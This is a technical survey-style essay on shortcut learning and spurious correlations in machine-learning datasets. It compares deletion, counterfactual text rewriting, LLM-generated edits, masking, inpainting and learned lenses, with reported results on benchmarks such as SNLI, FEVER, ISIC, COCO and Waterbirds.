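Adding data avoids the losses that come with deletion. A well-known example is VQA, a set of questions about images in which the wording of a question often gave away the likely answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky recount that, for the second version, its creators paired each question with another image that had a different answer. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" now comes with one image where the answer is the man and another where it is the woman. A model that ignores the images must give the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one.

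This works because the builders chose each new image to break a particular cue. Adding whatever data is available can have the opposite effect. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used chest X-rays from four sources, which they treated as four hospitals. For nine diagnostic labels, they trained one model on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models on images from both hospitals.

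Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the 108 combinations of hospitals and labels, even though the test included that hospital. The groups were patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images the same, so that the second hospital's images replaced some of the first's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of the combinations.

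The likely cause is that diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others. In MIMIC, the largest of the four collections, 6.8% of the images show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another collection, NIH. If someone combines the two, MIMIC supplies about 68% of the images but 92% of the pneumonia cases. Merging them therefore makes an image's source a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, even though the source doesn't help predict it within either collection.

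Compton and colleagues checked whether the models used the hospital to predict the diagnosis. A model that does so should become more accurate for patients for whom the hospital points to the right diagnosis and less accurate for the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 combinations where worst-group accuracy fell. Networks trained only to detect disease also often encoded enough information to distinguish perfectly between hospitals that were not in their training data.

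Adding a hospital's data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but usually did not help with pneumonia. Both conditions are much more common at some hospitals than others, but pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray, so the shortcut may improve a model's predictions more. Harm was also more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of patients with the disease.

Deleting images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but not reliably in the cases where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse. Sometimes training on the balanced data gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on either the single hospital's data or the unbalanced data from both. Compton and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each hospital and diagnosis, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group of patients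 falls.

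## Removing shortcuts by rewriting text

Deletion removed 16 of TruthfulQA's 22 questions about superstitions, where the true answer is often a denial. Rewriting the answers might have kept these questions in the dataset. For example, "Breaking a mirror has no effect on your luck" could become "Your luck stays the same after you break a mirror", which is just as true but contains no negation.

That edit removes a cue and preserves the label. Other edits leave the cue in place and change the core feature so that the label flips. Researchers call adding such edited items to training data counterfactual augmentation. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference. The premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, so it entails the hypothesis "The two children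 near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the entailment into a contradiction. Across the two versions, "lady", "near" and the other unchanged words occur equally often with each label.

Edits that keep the label and edits that change it correct opposite faults. Some models change their predictions in response to irrelevant edits. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a classifier rates a review of a disappointing Spielberg film as positive until "Lee" replaces the director's name. Training on both versions with the same label should teach the model to ignore the name. Training on pairs with opposite labels addresses the other fault, where a model still predicts "entailment" after "eating" becomes "drinking", even though the label has changed.

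### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues worked out when a set of edited items would be free of single-word cues. They start from their model of biased collection, in which a share 1/(2 − r) of the items containing a word such as "amazing" are positive. Someone then picks items at random, edits each one and labels the result by hand. Two quantities describe what the editing does to a word:

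- The edit sensitivity s is the share of edited items containing the word whose label changed.
- The flip probability e is the share of those same items in which the edit added the word.

Their proposition states that the word no longer predicts the label in the edited items if r = 0, s = 1/2 or e = 1, and otherwise still does. Rearranging their formula shows why:

p(positive | word, after editing) − 1/2 = (1 − e) × (1 − 2s) × r / (2(2 − r)).

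The last factor is the word's original lean towards the positive label. When r is one half, two-thirds of the items with the word are positive, so the lean is one-sixth. Items where the edit added the word don't contribute to the lean, because in this model items without the word are evenly split between the labels. Among the rest, changing an item's label reverses the lean, so the lean cancels out if half of the labels change.

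Only s = 1/2 is useful in practice. If r is zero, there was no bias to remove. If e is 1 for every word, no edited item keeps any word from its original, so the edits are not small.

When every edit changes the label, 1 − 2s is −1, so a word that the editors leave alone predicts the label as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. The proposition covers only the edited items. If the training set also includes the originals, the two opposite associations cancel. This doesn't happen for words that the editors insert, because the originals lack them.

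The proposition also assumes that words occur independently, and that the chance of editing a word is unrelated to the chance of changing the label. Gardner and colleagues call these assumptions very strong and say that human edits to real text cannot meet them. For example, if an editor makes positive reviews negative by inserting "not", every inserted "not" ends up in a negative review, even if the original data was balanced. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as a guideline, and recommend that editors change the label about half the time, keep those changes unrelated to which words they edit, and monitor the word statistics.

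They compared the guideline with existing edits to two datasets. Many words predicted the answer in BoolQ's original yes-or-no questions, but in the edited questions almost every word's association with the answer was within the range expected by chance. The median edit sensitivity was 0.429. For IMDb film reviews the median was 1.00, and word cues were about as common in the edited reviews as in the originals. Both results fit the proposition, but the datasets also differ in task and kind of text. The mean sensitivity for BoolQ was only 0.348, so some of its words were far from the ideal of one half.

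### Why edited data often fails to help

An edit that stops a shortcut from predicting the label can also stop part of the core feature from predicting it. In the pair about the pizza, "two" occurs once with each label, just as "lady" does. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to rely only on verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children", which a model trained on ordinary data might catch.

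Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model. If the edits change every core feature, the trained model gives the shortcut no weight. If they change only some, the model treats the others like shortcuts. In the case they analyse, the shortcut is as strong as all the core features together, and edits that cover less than about 77% of the core signal make the model worse than no editing would.

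They tested the idea on SNLI pairs whose labels crowd workers had flipped. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. These are the accuracies on different types of edit, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
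| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other types shown. Training on phrase replacements generalized better, probably because the category is broad and includes many word swaps.

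The variety of edits therefore matters. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs. Collecting more edits worked less well. Edited SNLI data beat the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because the workers kept making the same kinds of change. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

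*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly reports that adding edited pairs improved accuracy on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs did. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

Crowd workers' edits can also strengthen the shortcuts they are supposed to remove. Joshi and He found that hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI. They then tested models on pairs with a negation in the hypothesis but no contradiction. On one set of such pairs, accuracy fell from 57.5% with ordinary training to 49.6% with training on the edited data. On another, it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Inserting a negation is an easy way to flip a label, so workers asked to flip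 labels used negations, as SNLI's original writers had.

The edited data also had a stronger link between word overlap and entailment. The experiment couldn't show further harm to the models from this, because with both kinds of training they already scored below 10% accuracy on the HANS pairs where words overlap without entailment.

Larger edits may avoid some of this repetition. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely than a minimal edit allows. On most tests with text from other sources, sentiment classifiers trained with these reviews did better than those trained with crowd workers' edits. The crowd workers' edits gave better results on reviews that people had edited, possibly because the training and test edits were alike.

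### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can rewrite thousands of items cheaply, but a person or program still has to choose the cues and check the labels. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) selects text to rewrite without naming any cue. Its main test uses FEVER, a dataset of claims that Wikipedia evidence supports or refutes. The program represents each claim as a list of numbers based on how distinctive its words are and where they appear. A claim gets a high shortcut score if its list is unlike those of claims with the other label.

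GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then writes several new versions of each high-scoring claim, with instructions to preserve the label. In a separate session, the same model checks whether the evidence still supports or refutes each version. The program replaces the original claim with the accepted version that has the lowest shortcut score, then repeats the process.

On a version of FEVER's test set designed to make its shortcuts useless, BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7% and RoBERTa's from 67.0% to 69.2%. These gains are modest, given that results varied by one or two points between runs. In a sample of 500 claims, rewriting reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36.2%, although nobody had specified negation as a shortcut. But negation could still predict the label as well as before if it fell by the same proportion in both classes.

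The paper's main text reports no test for new cues. The shortcut score can't be used as that test, because the program selects rewrites for their low scores. For example, if the program rewrites more refuted claims than supported ones, traces of GPT-3.5's style will predict "refuted" regardless of the score.

Yang and colleagues suspect this kind of problem in an earlier method, CrossAug. It generates negative versions of claims and edits the evidence to match. CrossAug raised BERT's accuracy on the ordinary FEVER test from 87.9% to 90.3%, but slightly lowered it on the test without shortcuts, from 64.1% to 63.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest the generated pairs may contain shortcuts of their own.

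*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to choose the cues. It trains several classifiers on the same data and finds the words that matter most to each. It treats a word as part of the core feature if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as spurious if only a minority do. This rule could misclassify a strong shortcut. Any model trained on SNLI is likely to learn that "nobody" predicts contradiction, so a majority vote could classify "nobody" as core.

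A language model then breaks each text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It alters the statements that contain core words to flip the label, keeps those that contain spurious words, and turns the result back into prose. With these texts added to its training data, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2% on IMDb reviews that people had edited, and from 70.2% to 75.8% on edited SNLI pairs. Jin and colleagues didn't closely evaluate how accurate the model's conversions were, and they don't describe a separate check that each new label is right. They acknowledge that this simplification of the text may introduce new spurious patterns, but they don't report testing for them.

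Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, targets specific word pairs in SNLI hypotheses. The method scores a word pair w for a label l as

log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)).

The first factor favours common word pairs, and the second favours those that predict the label. Taking the logarithm of the count stops very common phrases from dominating. A standard score without the logarithm ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of hypotheses containing that phrase are contradictions. The new score ranks "nobody is" first, a phrase that occurs 1,784 times with contradictions and almost never with another label.

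GPT-5-mini keeps the hypothesis unchanged and edits a few words of the premise so that the label flips. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside" and the model changes the premise to put the boys' trampoline inside. GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash must both approve each edit. This check is stricter than RAZOR's, although GPT-5-mini is judging its own edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava used edits to test classifiers, they also used code to confirm that the targeted pattern was gone.

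Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of pairs in which a model labels both the original and the edited version correctly. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0% after further training on 14,631 such pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI data. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%, but it fell to 84.1% when the training left out the ordinary data.

Román Jaimes did test for cues in the hypothesis. On the new pairs, a hypothesis-only model had a consistency of zero and an accuracy of 49.3%, not far above the 41.7% that comes from always choosing the most common label. Both versions in a pair have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a hypothesis-only model can never get both right. Its consistency must be zero, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. At 49.3%, the model got one version right in almost every pair, most likely the original, so the hypothesis still reveals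 what the label was before editing.

This matters if a model can recognise an edited premise. When the hypothesis contains "nobody is", the original premise goes with contradiction and the edited one with entailment. Neither the phrase nor the signs of editing predicts the label alone, but together they do. The same applies to any original labelled entailment or contradiction, because the method swaps those labels. It changes neutral originals to one or the other at random. A model that always recognised edited premises and always inferred the original label from the hypothesis could therefore get both labels right in two-thirds of the pairs, and in half of the rest, without comparing the premise with the hypothesis. Its consistency would be about 83%, slightly higher than the trained model's.

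Nothing indicates that the model did this, and the edits change only a few words, so they may leave only faint signs. But the consistency score can't rule out that the model did this, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. A premise-only probe could find one other trace, since no edited premise is labelled "neutral", but it would miss the combined cue.

### The marks of model-written text

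A language model's writing can be easy to spot when it appears in only one class of a benchmark. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with invented ones that a language model wrote. Namjoo and colleagues found that the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Their six-feature probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.715 on TruthfulQA. A detector trained on HaluEval QA could do very well by learning to label long answers as false.

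The problem also affects HaluBench, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items directly from HaluEval QA. On those items, the probe reached an AUC of 0.971 without using the question or the accompanying passage as input.

Matching the lengths might not be enough. MedHallu pairs the conclusions of medical studies with false answers written by a language model. The probe's AUC on it was 0.821 with all its features and 0.710 with word count alone, so the other features, which cover negation, hedging and vocabulary, must add information that length does not.

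These benchmarks compare different kinds of text as well as different authors, so a person who answered in full sentences would also stand out beside two-word answers. Even so, relying on one language model increases the risk of artefacts. Gardner and colleagues suggest that having many annotators helps if their habits are unrelated, because the habits then tend to average out. A single model that writes every false answer is more like a single annotator, so its habits accumulate.

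### When the same rewriting for both classes is enough

The obvious precaution is to have the same language model rewrite both classes with the same instructions, so that its general style appears in both.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this idea to measure what a reward model responds to. They ask GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and compare the reward model's scores before and after. But GPT-4o also corrects typing errors without being asked, so the change in score includes the effect of the corrections. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the new text to change the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

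The researchers tested the method by asking whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which it presumably doesn't. They added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. This would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by two points. But when GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the corrections explain the whole difference. Across the dataset, the estimate of the vowel's effect from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

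Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they affect the reward independently of the attribute under study. The second assumption is about measuring rewards, but the first also applies to cleaning a dataset. A rewriter that makes different unintended changes to true and false answers creates a new cue, even if it rewrites every item.

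Rewriting could introduce a new shortcut even if the instructions are identical for both classes. A language model asked to rephrase a superstition might add "some people believe", but leave the true answer as a plain statement. A validator could have a similar effect by rejecting more rewrites from one class than from the other. And if the original answers differ in length, a rewriter that roughly preserves length will keep that shortcut.

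Treating the two classes alike is also not always enough. In Román Jaimes's data, the model edits premises for both entailments and contradictions, yet the combined cue remains possible because every original with "nobody is" has one label and every edited version has the other. Rewriting the original premises too, without changing their labels, would make the signs of editing less informative. Another option is to follow RATE and replace the original and its edit with two rewritten versions. This requires the second rewrite to leave the same marks as the first. A model that corrects typing errors would meet that condition, because one pass removes them all, but a model that makes a text slightly longer each time would not.

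Another remedy is to add training pairs in which traces of editing don't predict the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and trains a reward model to prefer the better version. These edits may also change spurious features, so the method places pairs of answers under a new question, to which the edited quality is irrelevant, and labels them as ties. A reward model that prefers one answer for its style will then get these pairs wrong.

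Extra rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rounds on 25,000 film reviews. Checking the results is harder because, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, someone must verify again that every rewritten answer is true.

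## Removing shortcuts by editing images

Editing a shortcut out of an image involves choosing which pixels to replace and what to put there. A program can cover a region with a flat colour, fill it with generated content, or replace the whole background. Each method relies on assumptions about where the shortcut is and how much of the image it takes up. Most methods can deal with a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, because it is small and far from the lungs. A ruler lying across a mole is harder to deal with, and so is a tendency to photograph one group of people from closer up.

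### Covering the lesion

Masking replaces the pixels in a chosen region with a constant, usually black or grey. Cropping discards everything outside a chosen rectangle. Both methods rely on the shortcut and the core feature occupying different parts of the picture, and on a person or program being able to find the boundary between them.

An experiment on skin-lesion pictures shows how much information can remain after masking. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones in 2,594 pictures from ISIC. They covered more and more of what a dermatologist would look at, and trained and tested a new network at each step. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then hid the outline under a black rectangle. In the last step, they made the rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels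 in pictures of 299 by 299, which covered about 70% of most pictures.

A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with the background replaced. They averaged all the training pictures pixel by pixel and put this average in place of everything outside the lesion, in every training and test picture. These are the AUCs on ISIC:

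| What covers the lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black fill, outline still visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black rectangle over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With the largest rectangle and the original background, the pictures showed only a margin of skin, yet the network's AUC was 0.711. In a separate study, 157 dermatologists reached an AUC of 0.67 on 100 ISIC pictures with the lesions fully visible. The comparison is loose because the pictures were different, but it makes the network's score hard to attribute to medical knowledge. Entirely black pictures gave an AUC of 0.50, the expected chance level.

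The right-hand column points to a weakness of masking itself. With identical backgrounds and a rectangle hiding each lesion, the pictures should have differed only in the rectangle's size and position, and that was enough for an AUC of 0.670. Dermatologists do treat size as a sign of melanoma, but the clinics did not photograph lesions at a common scale, so a lesion's size in the picture partly reflects how the picture was taken. A mask that follows an object's outline reveals the object's shape and position. Cropping can also reveal lesion size, because if a program crops tightly around each lesion and enlarges the result to a standard size, small lesions come out blurrier.

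### Why the second paper is called "Not So Fast"

Cleaning the dataset by replacing everything in each image except the lesion lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815. The drop alone doesn't show whether the cleaning worked, because it may come partly from losing a shortcut and partly from losing real information in the surrounding skin.

Bissoto and colleagues therefore labelled seven suspected artefacts by hand: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel that doctors apply, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and coloured patches. Each had only a modest correlation with malignancy. The network may have combined many weak cues, but the researchers think it more likely that it used differences in equipment that people can't see. Networks trained to detect the seven artefacts one at a time did so with AUCs between 0.853 and 0.982, and between 0.713 and 0.979 with 90% of the picture covered.

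The researchers then built what they call trap sets, in which the artefacts go with one diagnosis in the training pictures and with the opposite one in the test pictures. They compared background replacement with a method that leaves the pictures alone and changes the training. It adds a small classifier for each artefact and reverses that classifier's training signal, so that the main network gets worse at representing the artefact. These are the AUCs for ResNet18, a small image network, on the trap test and on a separate collection called the Atlas:

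| Method | Trap test | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Unlearning the artefacts | 0.514 | 0.760 |

Both methods helped on the trap test, but neither came close to the 0.8 or more that networks reach on ordinary ISIC pictures. Replacing the background raised a larger network's score only from 0.526 to 0.558, and lowered its score on the Atlas by six points. Hair, bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where replacing the background can't remove them. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the problem needs to be solved inside the model instead of in the pixels, although with ResNet18 the pixel edit was the better of the two methods on their trap test.

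In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) avoided editing medical images because it is difficult and may introduce new artefacts. They used ISIC images of skin lesions, in which half of the benign lesions have a coloured bandage beside them, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. They translated a trained network's internal activity into a larger set of more specific features, found the 1% that correlated most with bandages, and set those to zero. With 25 labelled images from each group, accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for one network, but only from 38.6% to 52.8% for an older one. The dataset still contains the shortcut, so anyone who trains a new model on it has to repeat the process.

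### Gender cues in photographs

Some cues have no location at all. Models trained on everyday photographs can learn stereotyped links between gender and objects or activities, and several research groups have tried to prevent this by hiding the people. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured what remains. They trained networks to predict whether the person in a picture was labelled male or female, using altered versions of COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs:

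| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 0.796 |
| The person's outline in white on black | 0.748 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| The rectangle in white on black | 0.580 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 0.580 |

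A rectangle hides more than an outline, because an outline still shows hair, clothes and posture. But the rectangle's size still gives some information, since the people labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average and those labelled male 13%. The average colour probably predicts the label because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up.

The objects in an image also help predict gender. A simple classifier given only a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were present reached 0.754. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women. When the list covered only ten kinds chosen at random, the classifier still reached 0.580.

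Meister and colleagues also examined an automatic method that trains one network to erase whatever another uses to recognise gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% belonged to the background, and it removed about a fifth of all background pixels. Much of what it erased could be needed to recognise objects, which is COCO's purpose. The researchers conclude that removing gender from such datasets is largely infeasible, and recommend using methods that explicitly account for gender and reporting accuracy separately for each group. Their scores show that gender is detectable in the images, but do not establish that a model trained for another task would use it.

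### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting fills a masked region with generated content that fits its surroundings, so it should leave no silhouette. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested this by removing the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways. A trained classifier identified the species correctly in 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after they blurred the bird, 13.3% after they greyed it out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after they replaced it with random noise. However, the bird's shape was still visible in the noise. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the content has gone, because an unnatural picture can also make the classifier fail.

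The experiment removed the core feature because its aim was to explain classifiers. Removing a background is harder. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the same tool to fill in everything except the bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. The tool had learned to fill gaps from what surrounds them, and only the bird was left to copy. Newer editing tools also follow a written description of the wanted background, which avoids this failure.

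Swapping in a real background avoids the need to generate one. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, so a program can easily paste the same bird onto another scene. In Alavi's experiments, training on images with exact background swaps raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 93.5%. With ordinary photographs, however, someone must first cut the object out, and a sloppy cut leaves a rim of the old background or removes part of the object.

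### A lens that learns what to erase

All of these methods work only if the shortcut's location is known. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) train a network to find it. They place a small image-editing network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. They train the classifier to predict the label and the lens to change the picture so that the classifier fails. Minderer and colleagues had introduced the idea in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) for networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, where it made the networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

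The lens has two parts. One produces a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which says how much to change it. The other produces replacement pixels R. The edited picture is

I′ = A × R + (1 − A) × I,

where I is the original. With nothing to restrain it, the lens would simply paint over everything. It therefore pays a penalty of

max(ρ, average of A) − ρ,

which is zero until the edited share of the picture exceeds a budget ρ. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 2.5% lets the lens replace about 26 pixels for free.

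Early versions oscillated because once the lens had erased a shortcut, the classifier stopped using it, and the lens then stopped erasing it. Müller and colleagues fixed this by also giving the classifier the unedited picture, so that it kept using the shortcut.

They planted shortcuts in training pictures and measured accuracy on clean ones:

| Pictures | Planted shortcut | Without lens | With lens |
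|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Ten kinds of object | Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Ten kinds of object | Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Text across the whole picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recoloured the dots when only their colour mattered and painted them out when their position mattered. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for dots and logos, but about a third of it for the text, which stretched across the whole picture. Müller and colleagues assume that shortcuts are small and local while core features are spread out, and they leave shortcuts such as backgrounds and lighting to future work.

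This assumption could do harm in medicine, where the core feature may itself be small. A lens cannot distinguish a hairline fracture from a hospital's marker, since both are small and both predict the label. The budget is also hard to set. The best value was roughly the share of the picture that the shortcut covered, but the researchers found it by measuring accuracy on clean pictures, which someone with only an uncleaned dataset does not have.

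On a real collection of chest X-rays, the lens removed text and markers from the corners. Heatmaps showed that the classifier's attention moved from the corners towards more relevant areas, including the lungs. There was no clean test set, so the researchers could not measure whether diagnosis improved.

A related attempt by Alavi failed. An adversarial network proposed edits, and an automatic validator checked whether the object was still recognisable. The network painted over the object, and the validator accepted between 79% and 92% of those edits. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.2%, compared with 74.1% without edits.

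### How an edit becomes a cue

Many current inpainting tools use latent diffusion. An encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller code, a second network generates new code for the masked region, and a decoder turns the entire code back into pixels. The whole picture passes through the encoder and decoder, which together form an autoencoder, so even pixels outside the mask come out slightly different.

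What mostly disappears is fine noise, such as the random speckle of a camera's sensor. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain the loss with a standard identity. For a pixel value x and a code z,

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The first term on the right is the variation the code captures, and the second is the variation it misses. A decoder trained to minimise squared error produces the average of all the pictures that fit the code, so its output has only the first term. Suppose the scene contributes 100 to the variance of a pixel's brightness and the sensor's speckle contributes 4. If the code records the scene perfectly but none of the speckle, the variance falls from 104 to 100. Real autoencoders are trained in more complicated ways, but the researchers measured the same weakening of fine detail in them.

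The autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the shift in the unedited background's mix of fine and coarse detail, and the network that generates the new content accounted for 1.6%. The median edited region covered about 4% of the picture. One program for recognising AI-generated images classified 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been through the autoencoder. People are less sensitive to these traces. In one test, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of the inpainted pictures as edited, so a person who checks edits by eye will miss many.

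Suppose a dataset has pictures of 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign lesions, with rulers in 400 of the malignant pictures and 100 of the benign ones. A picture with a ruler is then malignant 80% of the time. If someone inpaints all 500 rulers, the autoencoder leaves weaker noise in those pictures than in the other 1,500. Because 80% of the edited pictures are malignant, this mark predicts the label exactly as well as the ruler did. If someone edits only one class, the mark predicts the label perfectly. A network can easily pick up the mark, since even a linear probe distinguished edited pictures from real ones by their backgrounds with an AUC of 0.941.

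As with rewritten text, the remedy is to process every item alike. In the example, the other 1,500 pictures would go through the same autoencoder, with the same settings and file format. This removes the difference in noise but not the generated patch where each ruler used to be. The program could also inpaint a ruler-shaped region in pictures that never had a ruler, so that they contain a similar patch. Bissoto and colleagues already treated every picture alike in applying the average background to all of them.

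Processing all the images in the same way removes some fine detail from each of them. This hardly matters for recognising birds, but it could matter for diagnoses that depend on texture. The same processing can also affect two classes to different degrees, because its effect varies with image content. Nebioglu and colleagues found a larger shift in cluttered indoor scenes than in portraits.

### What an automatic editor actually changed

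An edit can also fail by leaving the shortcut in place. Before using generated edits for training, Alavi tested three automatic editors on 200 pictures from each of several datasets. The first rewrote the whole picture according to an instruction. The second did the same, and a program then pasted the original object back in. The third inpainted only the area outside the object.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, served as the validator. It had to confirm that the main object was unchanged and that the editor had applied the edit. Separate detectors, trained on pictures with known backgrounds, then checked what had really happened. For background swaps on Waterbirds, the results were:

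| Editor | Edits accepted | Accepted edits with the new background | Accepted edits that altered the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 40.0% | 30.0% | 63.7% |
| Whole picture, bird pasted back | 84.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Inpainting outside the bird | 88.0% | 53.4% | 0% |

When the object was not protected, the editor redrew it in 75% to 81% of pictures, depending on the dataset, and the validator accepted many of these. An edited picture keeps its old label, so the label may be wrong if, for example, a redrawn bird looks like another species. Alavi's theory shows that a small share of such errors can undo the benefit of cleaning. Protecting the object solved this problem.

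The validator was much worse at detecting when nothing had changed. It marked the inpainting editor's edit as applied in 92.5% of the Waterbirds pictures, but the detectors confirmed the new background in only about 53% of those. In the other accepted pictures, a program would record the shortcut as removed while the old background was still recognisable.

Success also depended on the type of shortcut. Inpainting produced the intended background in 48% to 79% of accepted edits across the datasets. Adding or removing a watermark worked in at most 9% of cases with any of the three editors, and changing a second object in pictures of cars worked in 18% to 27%. A tool that can replace a background is therefore not necessarily suited to simpler edits of small, local marks such as watermarks, which the lens handles well.

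These failures also made the generated edits less useful for training. On Waterbirds, generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact swaps raised it to 93.5%. On the car pictures, generated edits raised it from 20.0% to 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact edits. On a set of celebrity portraits, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, the generated edits didn't help.

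Repainting a region can shift a classifier's output even if the content stays the same. To test whether a model relies on a cue, Alavi therefore compared each real edit with a placebo, such as repainting the same region to match its existing content. Anyone who uses generated edits to test a model needs a similar control.

### Removing a cue that the model has already used

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. The paper's subtitle sounds discouraging: "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed". Wang and Lu ran each classifier on two versions of a picture, with and without the cue. Partway through the network, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the run without it and put them into the run with it. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this cancelled:

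W = (score with cue − score after the swap) / (score with cue − score without cue).

If the score for "waterbird" is 8 with water in the background and 3 without it, and the swap lowers it to 4, then W is (8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 0.8, which means the swap has cancelled 80% of the water's effect on the score.

W was high in early layers but collapsed in later ones, because information about the cue had spread to other parts of the network's representation, where a local swap could not undo it. This happened in 86% to 93% of the cases studied, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

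These experiments remove the cue inside the network, after the earlier layers have processed it. A model trained on clean pictures never sees the cue, so the finding is not evidence against editing training data.

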